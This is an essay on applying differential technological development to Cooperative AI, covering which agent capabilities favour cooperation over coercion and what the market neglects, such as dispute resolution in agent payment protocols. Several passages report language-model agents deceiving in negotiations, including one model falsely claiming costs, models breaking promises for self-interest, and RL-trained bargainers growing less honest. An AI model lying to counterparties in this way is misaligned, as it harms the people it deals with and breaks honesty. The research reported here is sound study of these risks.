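# Choosing which cooperative capabilities of AI to promote: differential technological development in Cooperative AI

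## Differential technological development and the four cooperative capabilities

Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it, so that protections arrive before the dangers. Since 2020, researchers in Cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI can help people and machines cooperate, have applied the idea to the capabilities of AI systems. Many capabilities that help a system reach an agreement also help it threaten or deceive, so these researchers have had to ask which ones should be developed first.

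### The order of inventions

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways in which humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its potential. He argued that a ban cannot reliably stop the development of a technology that is feasible and commercially attractive, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal to humanity. Even where bans fail, people can still affect how fast technologies develop and, potentially, in what order.

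Most of Bostrom's examples concern weapons. He argued that defences against destructive nanotechnology should be deployed before many independent powers can attack with it, and that research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors should stay ahead of research on biological warfare agents. He considered advances that help offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless they are made by countries "we identify as responsible", in which case they widen those countries' lead over possible enemies. Much of the argument about cooperative AI concerns capabilities that seem neutral in this sense.

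Sorting technologies is harder than the examples suggest. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than humans) among the possible causes of extinction, but in the same paper he put superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that people will have to face its dangers eventually, and that its early arrival would shorten their exposure to other dangers, such as those of nanotechnology. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the principle to the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies.

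Two decades after the first paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the principle into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development*. They sort technologies by how they interact. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies reduce that harm by modifying the risky technology, defensive technologies reduce it without changing that technology, and substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk.

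Fast cars are a simple example. Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, classes seat belts, crumple zones and airbags as defensive technologies in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, because they protect people without changing the basic technology of the car. This is debatable, since a belt bolted into a car arguably modifies it. A governor that keeps the engine below a set speed would count as a safety technology, and a railway as a substitute. None of these requires banning the car. An advocate of differential development would want seat belts to be ready when fast cars arrive, not after decades of road deaths.

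According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects, or at least spot them early, and someone can change its timing. They judge that both conditions sometimes hold. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version, uses a newer name for the approach.

Attempts to foresee a technology's uses can fail badly. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it. American engineers translated the book and used it in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg, who tells the story, thinks anticipation works better when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, such as the energy of nuclear reactions, or when the technology improves in small steps. He expects it to work worse for general-purpose technologies, whose effects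 are unpredictable and usually mixed. Skill at dealing with other agents is extremely general-purpose, so it will be hard to sort cooperative skills into beneficial and harmful ones.

### Can anyone change the order?

Differential technological development assumes that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Technological determinists doubt this. They think that inventions come when the preconditions are in place, that competition forces everyone to adopt them, and that the wishes of any one funder make little difference. Bostrom himself stated a precise version of this worry, the "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg discusses at length. According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

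The history of bans gives the conjecture some support. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s, and decades of global effort have not stopped the trade in recreational drugs. States had more success restricting human reproductive cloning, which few people wanted, and nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials and elaborate processing. Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective. He concludes that bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap to develop in secret, strongly desired, and held by many parties. Software that negotiates or persuades fits that description rather well.

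Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who co-wrote the 2022 paper and studied technological determinism for his doctorate, takes determinism more seriously than many scholars of technology do. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled an old saying that technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it, and argued that military and economic competition does. If one group gains an advantage by adopting a technology, he said, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

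Critics object that this way of talking takes agency away from citizens, who could otherwise imagine a different future for AI or refuse the one on offer. Dafoe answers that a naive picture of what is possible does not help people who want to shape history. He argues that the structure in which people act can resist a push with equal force, resist it weakly or amplify it, so history is not the sum of everybody's efforts. People should therefore put their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

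That answer implies that some sequences can be changed and others hardly at all, but it doesn't identify which are which. Sandberg argues more positively that even if people eventually invent everything, the order is often accidental, since many technologies develop slowly and independently, and some are known but unused for a long time before anyone invests in them. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had they come before, the New World might have escaped its massive pandemics.

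There are also precedents for deliberately accelerating a technology. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative shipments, so persistent early support helped a clean substitute catch up with fossil fuels. Cryptographers are building encryption that can withstand quantum computers before anyone has one powerful enough to break today's codes. Acceleration has an advantage over prohibition because one defector can defeat a ban, while a protective technology may need only one willing funder.

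The determinist objection therefore applies most strongly to the part of Bostrom's principle that concerns slowing dangerous work. Proposals in Cooperative AI mostly concern the other part, funding helpful work earlier. A determinist can still reply that competition would have produced the helpful work anyway, so the funding would achieve very little. The strength of that reply depends on how neglected the work is.

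### Cooperative AI and its four capabilities

Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in defining technology broadly to include methods, techniques and principles for designing institutions. *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, extends the principle of differential technological development to progress of every kind. The extension matters because Cooperative AI is largely about skills rather than devices.

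*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), written for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made the case for the field. It defines Cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Seven of the eight authors worked wholly or partly at the AI company DeepMind, and Dafoe later helped to found the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds such research.

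They distinguish this from alignment, the effort to give a machine the preferences its human principal intends. Alignment is a "vertical" problem between a person and their machine, while cooperative AI is mainly "horizontal", dealing with several principals whose preferences all count. Two AI assistants might each be perfectly loyal to their own user and still fail to strike a deal that both users would welcome.

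They also thought machine learning had focused too much on pure conflict. Its famous successes came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In a rough keyword analysis, about 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on such games, compared with 2 percent in economics papers.

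Dafoe and colleagues group the capabilities that cooperation needs under four headings, which they illustrate with self-driving cars. Understanding is the ability to take account of what others will do, believe and want, as when a car works out whether a fast-walking pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication is the ability to exchange information that others can interpret and, where interests conflict, trust, as when a car urgently warns the drivers behind it of debris on the road. Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to a future action so that others can rely on it. In busy traffic, for example, car B may make room for car A to cross several lanes, but only if A commits to moving on rather than staying in B's lane. Institutions are the norms, rules and organisations that structure everyone's behaviour, such as congestion charges set to serve the welfare of the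 whole population.

A capability here is something a system can do, whether or not it is inclined to do it. For example, a car that can make binding promises may never make one.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

What follows uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the illustrative payoffs below, the first number in each cell goes to Row and the second to Column.

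| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and since the game is symmetrical, so does Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Dafoe and colleagues use smaller numbers (1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5), but the dilemma is the same because the payoffs rank in the same order.

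In this mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1, but each most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. A move from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes someone better off and no one worse off. It also raises social welfare, here the sum of the payoffs, from 2 to 6. A move from 5, 0 to 3, 3 raises social welfare from 5 to 6, but it is not a Pareto improvement because Row loses 2 points and so has good reason to resist it.

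Better understanding does not help these players, who already know the payoffs perfectly. Talk does not help either. Row may promise to cooperate, but Column knows that Row will still gain by defecting, so the promise is not credible. A promise or threat is credible when the other party has good reason to expect the speaker to carry it out, because the speaker will want to or because something will force the speaker to.

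A commitment device, meaning anything that binds an agent to a future action, can supply what is missing. The commitment has to be conditional, because if Row simply binds itself to cooperate, Column defects and gets 5. If Row instead commits to cooperate if and only if Column does, in a way that Column can see and Row cannot undo, Column gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

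Institutions reach the same result by changing the game. A fine of more than 2 points for each defection is enough, since defecting then yields less than 3 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector. Repetition can also work. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Steady cooperation yields 3/(1 − *p*) on average, while defecting now yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) on average. Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more.

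### Promise and threat

Commitment looks less benign in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or hold course. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does; if only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If one driver can credibly commit to holding course, the other's best reply is to swerve. This averts the crash, and they present it as a case where commitment helps. But compared with both drivers swerving, the committed driver has used a threat to take half a point from the other, and if both commit at once, they crash.

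The problem extends to all four capabilities. Coercion means getting something from another party through threats or force, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that a coercer wants much the same skills as a cooperator. Understanding someone also means knowing their weak points. An agent that learns to send messages others accept as honest, and to detect lies, has learned most of what a good deceiver needs. Even knowing how to design institutions can help someone make others obey, or bend an existing institution to serve a few.

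Such skills resemble the neutral technologies in Bostrom's scheme, which help attackers and defenders alike, so the principle gives a reason to speed up their development only if some of them favour one side. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers can identify capabilities that are disproportionately useful for Pareto-improving cooperation rather than coercion, but they leave the question open. If the same skill can be used for both promises and threats, it is unclear which skills researchers should advance first.

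## Asymmetric benefit: which capabilities help cooperation more than coercion

If every cooperative skill also helps a coercer, researchers can only choose between skills by comparing how much each helps cooperation with how much it helps coercion. One skill may help people reach agreements in many situations and help an extortionist in a few, while another may do the reverse. Dafoe and colleagues called a capability "cooperation-biased" if it helps cooperation more than coercion.

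They also saw a practical obstacle to promoting cooperative skills alone. Competition between groups has plausibly driven the great advances in cooperation, both in evolution and in human history, so designers may want to train AI agents the same way. But agents that learn teamwork by fighting rival teams will probably learn to fight as well.

### The candidates

Dafoe and colleagues gave a reason for only one candidate, skill at cheap talk. Cheap talk is the game theorists' term for messages that are not binding and don't directly affect anyone's payoffs. They judged this skill "plausibly cooperation-biased" because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good.

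Ignoring a commitment doesn't protect against it the way ignoring a message can. In the game of Chicken, a driver can ignore the other's shout of "I won't swerve" because the shouter is still able to swerve. But if the other driver has visibly locked the steering wheel, the danger remains whether or not the first driver pays attention.

Theory gives the argument some support. When two parties' interests are completely opposed, neither wants to hear what the other wants to say. Game theorists predict that talk between parties with divergent interests will turn into what *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes as "babbling", messages that carry no information. Talk becomes more effective as interests come closer together. If this is right, a cheap-talk channel helps when the parties have something to cooperate about and otherwise has no effect.

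Dafoe and colleagues gave less argument for the other candidates. They suggested that trusted mediators, reputation systems, trusted hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying "may be" especially useful for honest revelation rather than deception. They also wondered whether multilateral commitment, such as a legal contract, is more cooperation-biased than unilateral commitment. All of these claims, including the one about cheap talk, were conjectures.

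### From a question to a funding policy

The question became a matter of funding policy at an online seminar on 10 March 2022. The speakers were Jesse Clifton, then a research analyst at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London. The discussants were Zoe Cremer (Oxford and Cambridge) and José Hernández-Orallo (Valencia and Cambridge).

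In the abstract of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), Clifton and Martin wrote that skills that help an agent succeed among other agents can lower social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. They urged the Foundation to focus on "skills that robustly lead to improvements in social welfare", an approach they called differential progress on cooperative intelligence. They said that such progress would have to be rigorously defined and measured before anyone could tell whether it was happening, and they presented their own attempt to do this as early-stage work.

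The Cooperative AI Foundation took up the idea and refers readers to the seminar. It defines cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments". It wants to favor progress on these over progress on dual-use capabilities, such as those useful for deception, manipulation or disempowering others.

Dafoe and colleagues proposed a slightly different test. They asked about Pareto-improving cooperation, in which nobody loses, whereas the Foundation asks about everyone's combined welfare. The two tests can disagree about coercion. In Chicken, a driver who forces the other to swerve takes half a point from them but leaves the sum unchanged, so a measure based on the sum would miss the threat.

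The Cooperative AI Foundation considers it an open question which capabilities help cooperation more than coercion. Its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, asks for assessments of whether particular capabilities are good or bad for cooperation on balance, either in general or in specific settings. *Back-fire Risks*, the unit on dual-use capabilities in its introductory course, says there is no clear answer yet to what differential development would look like in this field. The unit also classes essentially every capability that gives influence over others as dual-use. By that standard, skill at cheap talk is dual-use too, since people mostly talk to influence someone.

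### From the definition to a procedure

One can still turn the Foundation's definition into a procedure. List the environments, meaning the situations in which agents with the capability might find themselves, and give each one a weight for how much it matters, so that the weights add up to 1. In each environment, measure social welfare when the agents lack the capability and again when they have it, and call the change *d*. The formula below is an illustration and not the Foundation's own:

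average effect = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *w*₁ is the weight of the first environment, *d*₁ is the change in welfare there, and so on for all *n* environments. The worst case is the smallest of the *d*s. The procedure should report it with the average, because a capability that slightly improves a thousand purchases and once helps to start a war may have a good average. It should also record the largest loss to any single party, because adding up welfare hides transfers between parties.

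Welfare "with the capability" is hard to measure because it depends on how agents use the capability. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) reports a small test of such use, described as a differential-progress question in miniature. The researchers asked seven language models to help one side in ten invented local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. In a separate test of cooperative skill, two Claude models scored close to the maximum when asked for a fair compromise. The researchers also asked all seven models for an openly one-sided statement and, in another run, for the sharpest framing with brief caveats. On five-point scales, the second request raised the score for helping to manipulate by an average of 1.17 points compared with the first, and lowered the score for preserving opponents' concerns by 1.67.

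The sample is tiny, and the main judge was itself a Claude model. Still, the same writing skill produced both fair and slanted advocacy, depending only on the request. A test that gives agents friendly instructions in every environment would not reveal this.

### A worked example: the cheap-talk channel

The three games below are illustrations with invented payoffs. In each, the capability being tested is a channel that lets one player message the other before they act.

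In the coordination game, two friends want to meet at one of two equally good cafés. Each gets 2 if they choose the same café and 0 if they don't. Without a message, they choose at random and meet half the time, so each expects 1 and their expected payoffs sum to 2. If one can message the other, she says "the north café" and both go there, since she has no reason to lie. The sum rises to 4.

In the zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, one player hides a coin in either hand and the other guesses which. The loser pays the winner 1. Without a message, each player wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0. With the channel, the hider can say "left" and put the coin in the right hand. A guesser who believes this loses 1 every time, and one who ignores it still has an expected payoff of 0. In both cases the two players' payoffs sum to 0.

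In the bargaining game, a seller has an item that cost 6, and a buyer values it at 10. Without a message, they trade at a list price of 8 and gain 2 each, for a sum of 4. When the seller can send a message, the seller claims that the item cost 11, thinking the buyer might value it at as much as 14. If the buyer ignores the claim and insists on 8, the seller accepts, because 8 still yields a profit. A buyer who believes the claim concludes that no price can suit both of them and leaves. The sum then falls to 0, and the seller also loses the gain of 2.

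The table gives the change in the sum of payoffs for three kinds of listener, with the three games weighted equally.

| Listener | Coordination | Zero-sum | Bargaining | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores only messages the speaker could gain by faking | +2 | 0 | 0 | +0.67 | 0 |
| Believes every message | +2 | 0 (listener loses 1) | −4 | −0.67 | −4 |

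Dafoe and colleagues' argument holds for the first two listeners, who never end up worse off than they would with no channel, but it fails for the third. More generally, if the listener believes a self-serving lie with probability *q*, the average effect is (2 − 4*q*)/3, which is positive only when *q* is below one half. Whether cheap talk is cooperation-biased therefore depends on how gullible the listeners are, which experimenters can measure.

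### Do language models ignore each other's messages?

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that the small language models it studied mostly did not ignore non-binding messages from each other. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, among them the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without each agent sending a one-sentence message before every round. With messages, the share of rounds in which agents switched from one move to the other fell from 63.8 percent to 18.9 percent. Mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round, where the possible payoffs were 0, 1, 3 and 5.

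That benefit is an argument for cheap talk. But two of the four models had been alternating mechanically between their moves when they could not talk, so part of the gain probably came from breaking that habit. The effect was far smaller in the other two models. Also, none of the four games was zero-sum. In each, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, so talking could help them both.

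*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) offers a possible reason for the sensitivity. It describes a tension between models' training as helpful assistants and the demands of competitive play, which leaves them especially sensitive to what other agents do and, above all, say. A good assistant takes what it is told at face value, which is often a mistake in negotiation.

Sensitivity would matter less if language models told each other the truth. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that frontier models readily break public promises when it serves their self-interest. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), groups of agents sharing a limited resource sustained it better when they declared their intentions, but some agents used the declarations to mislead their neighbours. The agents almost never resorted to backstabbing, which the study classifies as the worst kind of lie.

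The illustration predicts harm in bargaining, and the evidence there is less reassuring. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 to GPT-5.1, which valued it at 26.6. Every offer from the buyer would have given the seller a profit, but the seller publicly claimed the opposite, and the buyer repeated the false claim when explaining its own reasoning. The seller, not the deceived buyer, then ended the talks without a trade by rejecting a final offer of 26, which would have earned the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. One conversation shows that this can happen, but not how often.

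*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) bears more directly on whether agents learn to ignore a harmful channel. It used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to make language models better at bargaining over everyday goods. The trained models bargained more successfully and less honestly. When buyer and seller trained together, the outcome favoured the sellers and total welfare fell below that of the untrained agents, even though the buyer had the chance to learn to discount the seller's claims.

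This suggests that being able to ignore a message, in principle, is weak protection, though it doesn't prove that the buyers became more gullible, since aggressive demands can also wreck deals. The protection is weak partly because the agents haggle over the same text channel that carries the lies, so a buyer who stops reading cannot buy anything. The argument for cheap talk leaves out this loss.

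*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) suggests a way to save part of the argument. In the study, five leading models played both roles in a set of games. The sender, who is a seller, job applicant or insurance claimant, wants to make a good impression. The receiver wants to know the truth and can check some claims at a cost. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, and vice versa. Adding a short playbook based on successful past games to the receivers' instructions made them harder to mislead in all three settings.

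Skill at cheap talk therefore includes at least two skills, persuasive speaking and discerning listening. Persuasive speaking helps honest and dishonest speakers alike. Discerning listening lowers *q* and protects the listener without obviously helping anyone harm others, so the case for calling it cooperation-biased is stronger.

### Who chooses the environments?

A sceptic can accept all the payoffs in the worked example and still reject the verdict, because the weights were arbitrary. The choice of environments can largely determine which capabilities look cooperative. If the coordination game has a weight of 60 percent and the others 20 percent each, the channel is beneficial even if listeners believe every lie, with an average effect of +0.4. If the bargaining game has the 60 percent weight instead, the channel is beneficial only if listeners believe fewer than one lie in six.

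The problem has already come up in practice. In 2024 the Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored the Concordia Contest, in which 25 teams submitted agents for text-based social situations, such as haggling in a market or organising a strike. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), including Clifton and Hernández-Orallo, set out to measure cooperative intelligence across many environments and partners, which is close to the Foundation's own wording. They built most of the situations so that an agent does well only by finding and taking opportunities for mutual gain.

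That is a sensible way to measure cooperative skill, but a poor way to find out whether a skill helps cooperation more than coercion. Persuasion was the ability that best separated the top agents from a simple baseline, but swindlers need it too. In environments with little room for swindling, persuasion will seem to favor cooperation.

An earlier contest, Melting Pot, was meant to reward agents that cooperate well with strangers in simulated worlds, but it went wrong in another way. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score* and found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in situations that demanded no cooperation. The winning team had reportedly written fixed rules for particular environments, and the researchers suspect that at least one top team had aimed for the situations where cooperation made little difference. So even environments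 that specialists chose in good faith can reward something other than cooperation.

Defenders of the procedure can reasonably reply that some verdicts do not depend on the weights. In the worked example, a listener who ignores only the messages a speaker could gain by faking never does worse in any game than with no channel, so the average effect cannot be negative whatever the weights. Where a capability helps in some environments and hurts in others, researchers can report the weights at which the verdict flips, as with the one lie in six above. A funder can then argue about which side of that threshold real life falls on, which is easier than arguing about whether a skill is good.

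Researchers can also make the list of environments harder to rig. Smith and colleagues kept 14 scenarios hidden until the final evaluation and put uncooperative partners into some of them. They ranked the agents by four methods, and the same three agents came out on top each time. This agreement answers only part of the objection, because all four methods used the same scenarios. Hiding scenarios does more, at least against entrants who tailor an agent to the test, and several participants reported that their agents scored much worse on the hidden ones. But it doesn't correct for bias in which scenarios the organisers thought to include. Smith and colleagues say that the 14 scenarios cover only some of the situations agents may meet.

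A stricter rule would let critics add environments, particularly ones where they expect the capability to do harm, and would count a capability as cooperation-biased only if it still favored cooperation in them. Few capabilities would pass. Discerning listening might, if nobody finds a setting in which it backfires. General skill at cheap talk would not, and a funder who wanted to promote it anyway would have to estimate how often listeners would believe a lie.

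## Neglect: what the market will build without help

The second criterion is neglect, meaning how unlikely it is that anyone would do the work soon without extra support. Funding a capability that clearly favours cooperation may still be a poor use of a charity's money if companies are about to build it anyway, because the grant would barely change the order in which technologies arrive.

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" and also considers the importance of the work and the prospects for progress. It notes that researchers often judge work differently. Several groups may knowingly race to solve the same problem, in which case one of them will probably solve it with or without the Foundation's money.

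Later guidance deals more directly with the market. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* says the Foundation avoids funding work that would probably happen "(soon) regardless of our support". This is often hard to judge, it says, but the Foundation is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because such research can usually attract other money. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call that the Foundation sponsors with Google DeepMind and three other funders, goes further. Its reviewers ask whether a clear "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. One example would be a safeguard that mostly benefits people who don't pay for it.

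### What a head start is worth

A simple formula shows why neglect matters:

value of support = yearly benefit × years brought forward × chance of adoption

The yearly benefit is a capability's average effect on welfare over a year of use, so it depends on the first criterion. The illustration below uses invented numbers to compare a messaging standard and a service for settling disputes between agents. Without help, companies would ship the messaging standard six months later, while the dispute service would be delayed five years and may never catch on.

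| | Messaging standard | Dispute service |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | 100 | 100 |
| Years brought forward | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance of adoption | 90% | 20% |
| Value of support | 45 | 100 |

Supporting the dispute service is worth more than twice as much as supporting the messaging standard, although the service will probably fail. It remains the better choice as long as its chance of adoption is above 9 percent. But neglect alone does not determine which to support. If the messaging standard were ten times as beneficial per year, supporting it would be worth 450. And if support brought the dispute service forward by only one year, its value would fall to 20, less than the messaging standard's.

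The formula also gives every year equal weight, but differential development aims to have protection in place before the danger arrives. Suppose strangers' agents start trading on a large scale in two years, and neither capability is useful before then. The messaging standard would be ready in time without help, so speeding it up achieves nothing. The dispute service would arrive three years too late without support, so supporting it is worth 100 × 3 × 0.2, or 60.

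### An early scorecard

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for usefulness and neglect. By usefulness he meant help in preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction, which is a different goal from cooperation. His neglect scores measure whether an area has made enough technical progress, not how much people talk about it. He called all the scores "entirely subjective".

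| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
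| Interpretability (making AI reasoning understandable) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch based several of the forecasts on what companies want. Advertisers have always needed to learn people's preferences, and technology companies need to make systems robust before they can sell them, so he did not expect preference learning or robustness to be very neglected. He also thought companies would take up interpretability, because developers work faster when they understand their own systems. He expected agent foundations to remain the most neglected area, followed by accountability, which makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI does.

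Critch did not combine the columns, but multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a ranking that depends on which year's neglect scores are used. With the 2020 scores, accountability comes first with 56 and interpretability second with 48. With the 2030 scores, accountability still leads with 40, but interpretability drops to 16, behind computational social choice, agent foundations and human-robot interaction. The later figures matter more for someone choosing a long research project.

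As of late 2026, Critch's guess that companies would want groups of interacting agents looks right. He scored research on training several agents together by reinforcement learning, but companies have mostly been connecting existing language-model agents, and his table has no row for the protocols this requires. Charities and companies also now fund research on the safety of interacting agents, as the joint call shows, so that subject is less neglected than it was.

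Critch's underlying worry has held up better. According to the notes to a 2020 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he thought existential risk was most likely to come from the side effects of many AIs and their owners competing where industry's incentives do not naturally cover safety. The joint call starts from a similar division between problems that market forces will solve and others that will "fall through the gaps".

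### Agents that can talk, identify themselves and pay

The market is now clearly building communication between agents without help. In April 2025, Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and hand over tasks. The commercial motive, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), was that companies with agents from different suppliers had been writing custom code for every pairing. IBM merged its own protocol into A2A within months of the launch, and the first stable version, in March 2026, added signed cards that let an agent prove its identity.

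Companies adopted A2A quickly. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of organisations supporting it grew from just over 50 to more than 150 in a year, among them Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Salesforce. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that rivals were still working together on protocols because they consider it essential that agents can talk to each other.

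The same is happening with payment. More than 60 organisations back Google's payment protocol, AP2. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who will not be present at the time of purchase signs limits on what an agent may buy. The agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase falls within the limits before they accept it, then return signed receipts.

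AP2 has plenty of competition. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Agent Pay and Google's Universal Cart, and calls the contest a land grab. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI announced a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

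A charity's money changes little in this kind of race. A2A went from launch to a stable version in eleven months, so a funder who had backed a similar standard at the start of 2025 would probably have gained only a few months.

### What the protocols leave out

The specifications show the gaps more clearly than the announcements do. The AP2 documents explain how the signed limits and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but they place dispute resolution "outside the scope" of the specification. They also exclude one shopping agent passing its authority to another. In A2A, an agent can pause a task until a person authorises the next step, but AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes draft text that leaves others to define what the authorisation covers, how long it is valid and how to revoke it.

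*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for 5,000 dollars. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so it is unclear who should bear the loss.

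Existing rules will cover some of these cases. Global News reports that Visa intends to handle disputes over agents' purchases by the same basic rules as any others, and OpenAI's wallet keeps the card companies' existing protections. But Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who founded the company Integria AI, thinks these rules do not make clear who bears the loss when the agent's judgement was at fault. Wagman argues that private standards work well for identity and payment because everyone gains when systems work together, but are weak on liability because every company involved would like someone else to pay. If so, liability is a good example of the incentive failure raised in the joint call.

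Other companies may still build what one specification leaves out, and people have started to fill this gap. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records what an agent agreed to and stops riskier choices until a person approves them. *ADRP* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft, would add an agreement to arbitrate to AP2's signed documents. Only the people or firms behind the agents could bring a dispute. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so this shows that someone has noticed the problem, not that the industry will adopt a solution. A basic dispute service will probably take less than five years to appear. Rules that make the company at fault pay could take longer.

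The market may also neglect reputation that carries over from one company to another, though this is less certain. The Linux Foundation's plans for A2A include a registry, testing tools and security guidance, but not a shared record of how agents have behaved. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* specifies a trust score from 0 to 1,000, with five tiers and a registry of endorsements, so reputation is not wholly neglected. But such a score helps strangers only if other companies accept it, and a company with good records of agents' conduct may prefer to keep them to itself.

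The argument that the market will neglect a cooperative capability is strongest when the capability protects people outside the transaction. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises the possibility that purchasing agents for several buyers could agree to cap what they pay suppliers. AP2 defines five roles, including the shopping agent, the merchant and the payment processor, and all five are part of the purchase. A supplier harmed by such a deal has none of these roles, and no customer will pay extra for a shopping agent that protects suppliers. Critch expected this sort of harm to stay neglected, because legal systems handle damage more easily when one party is responsible than when several cause it together.

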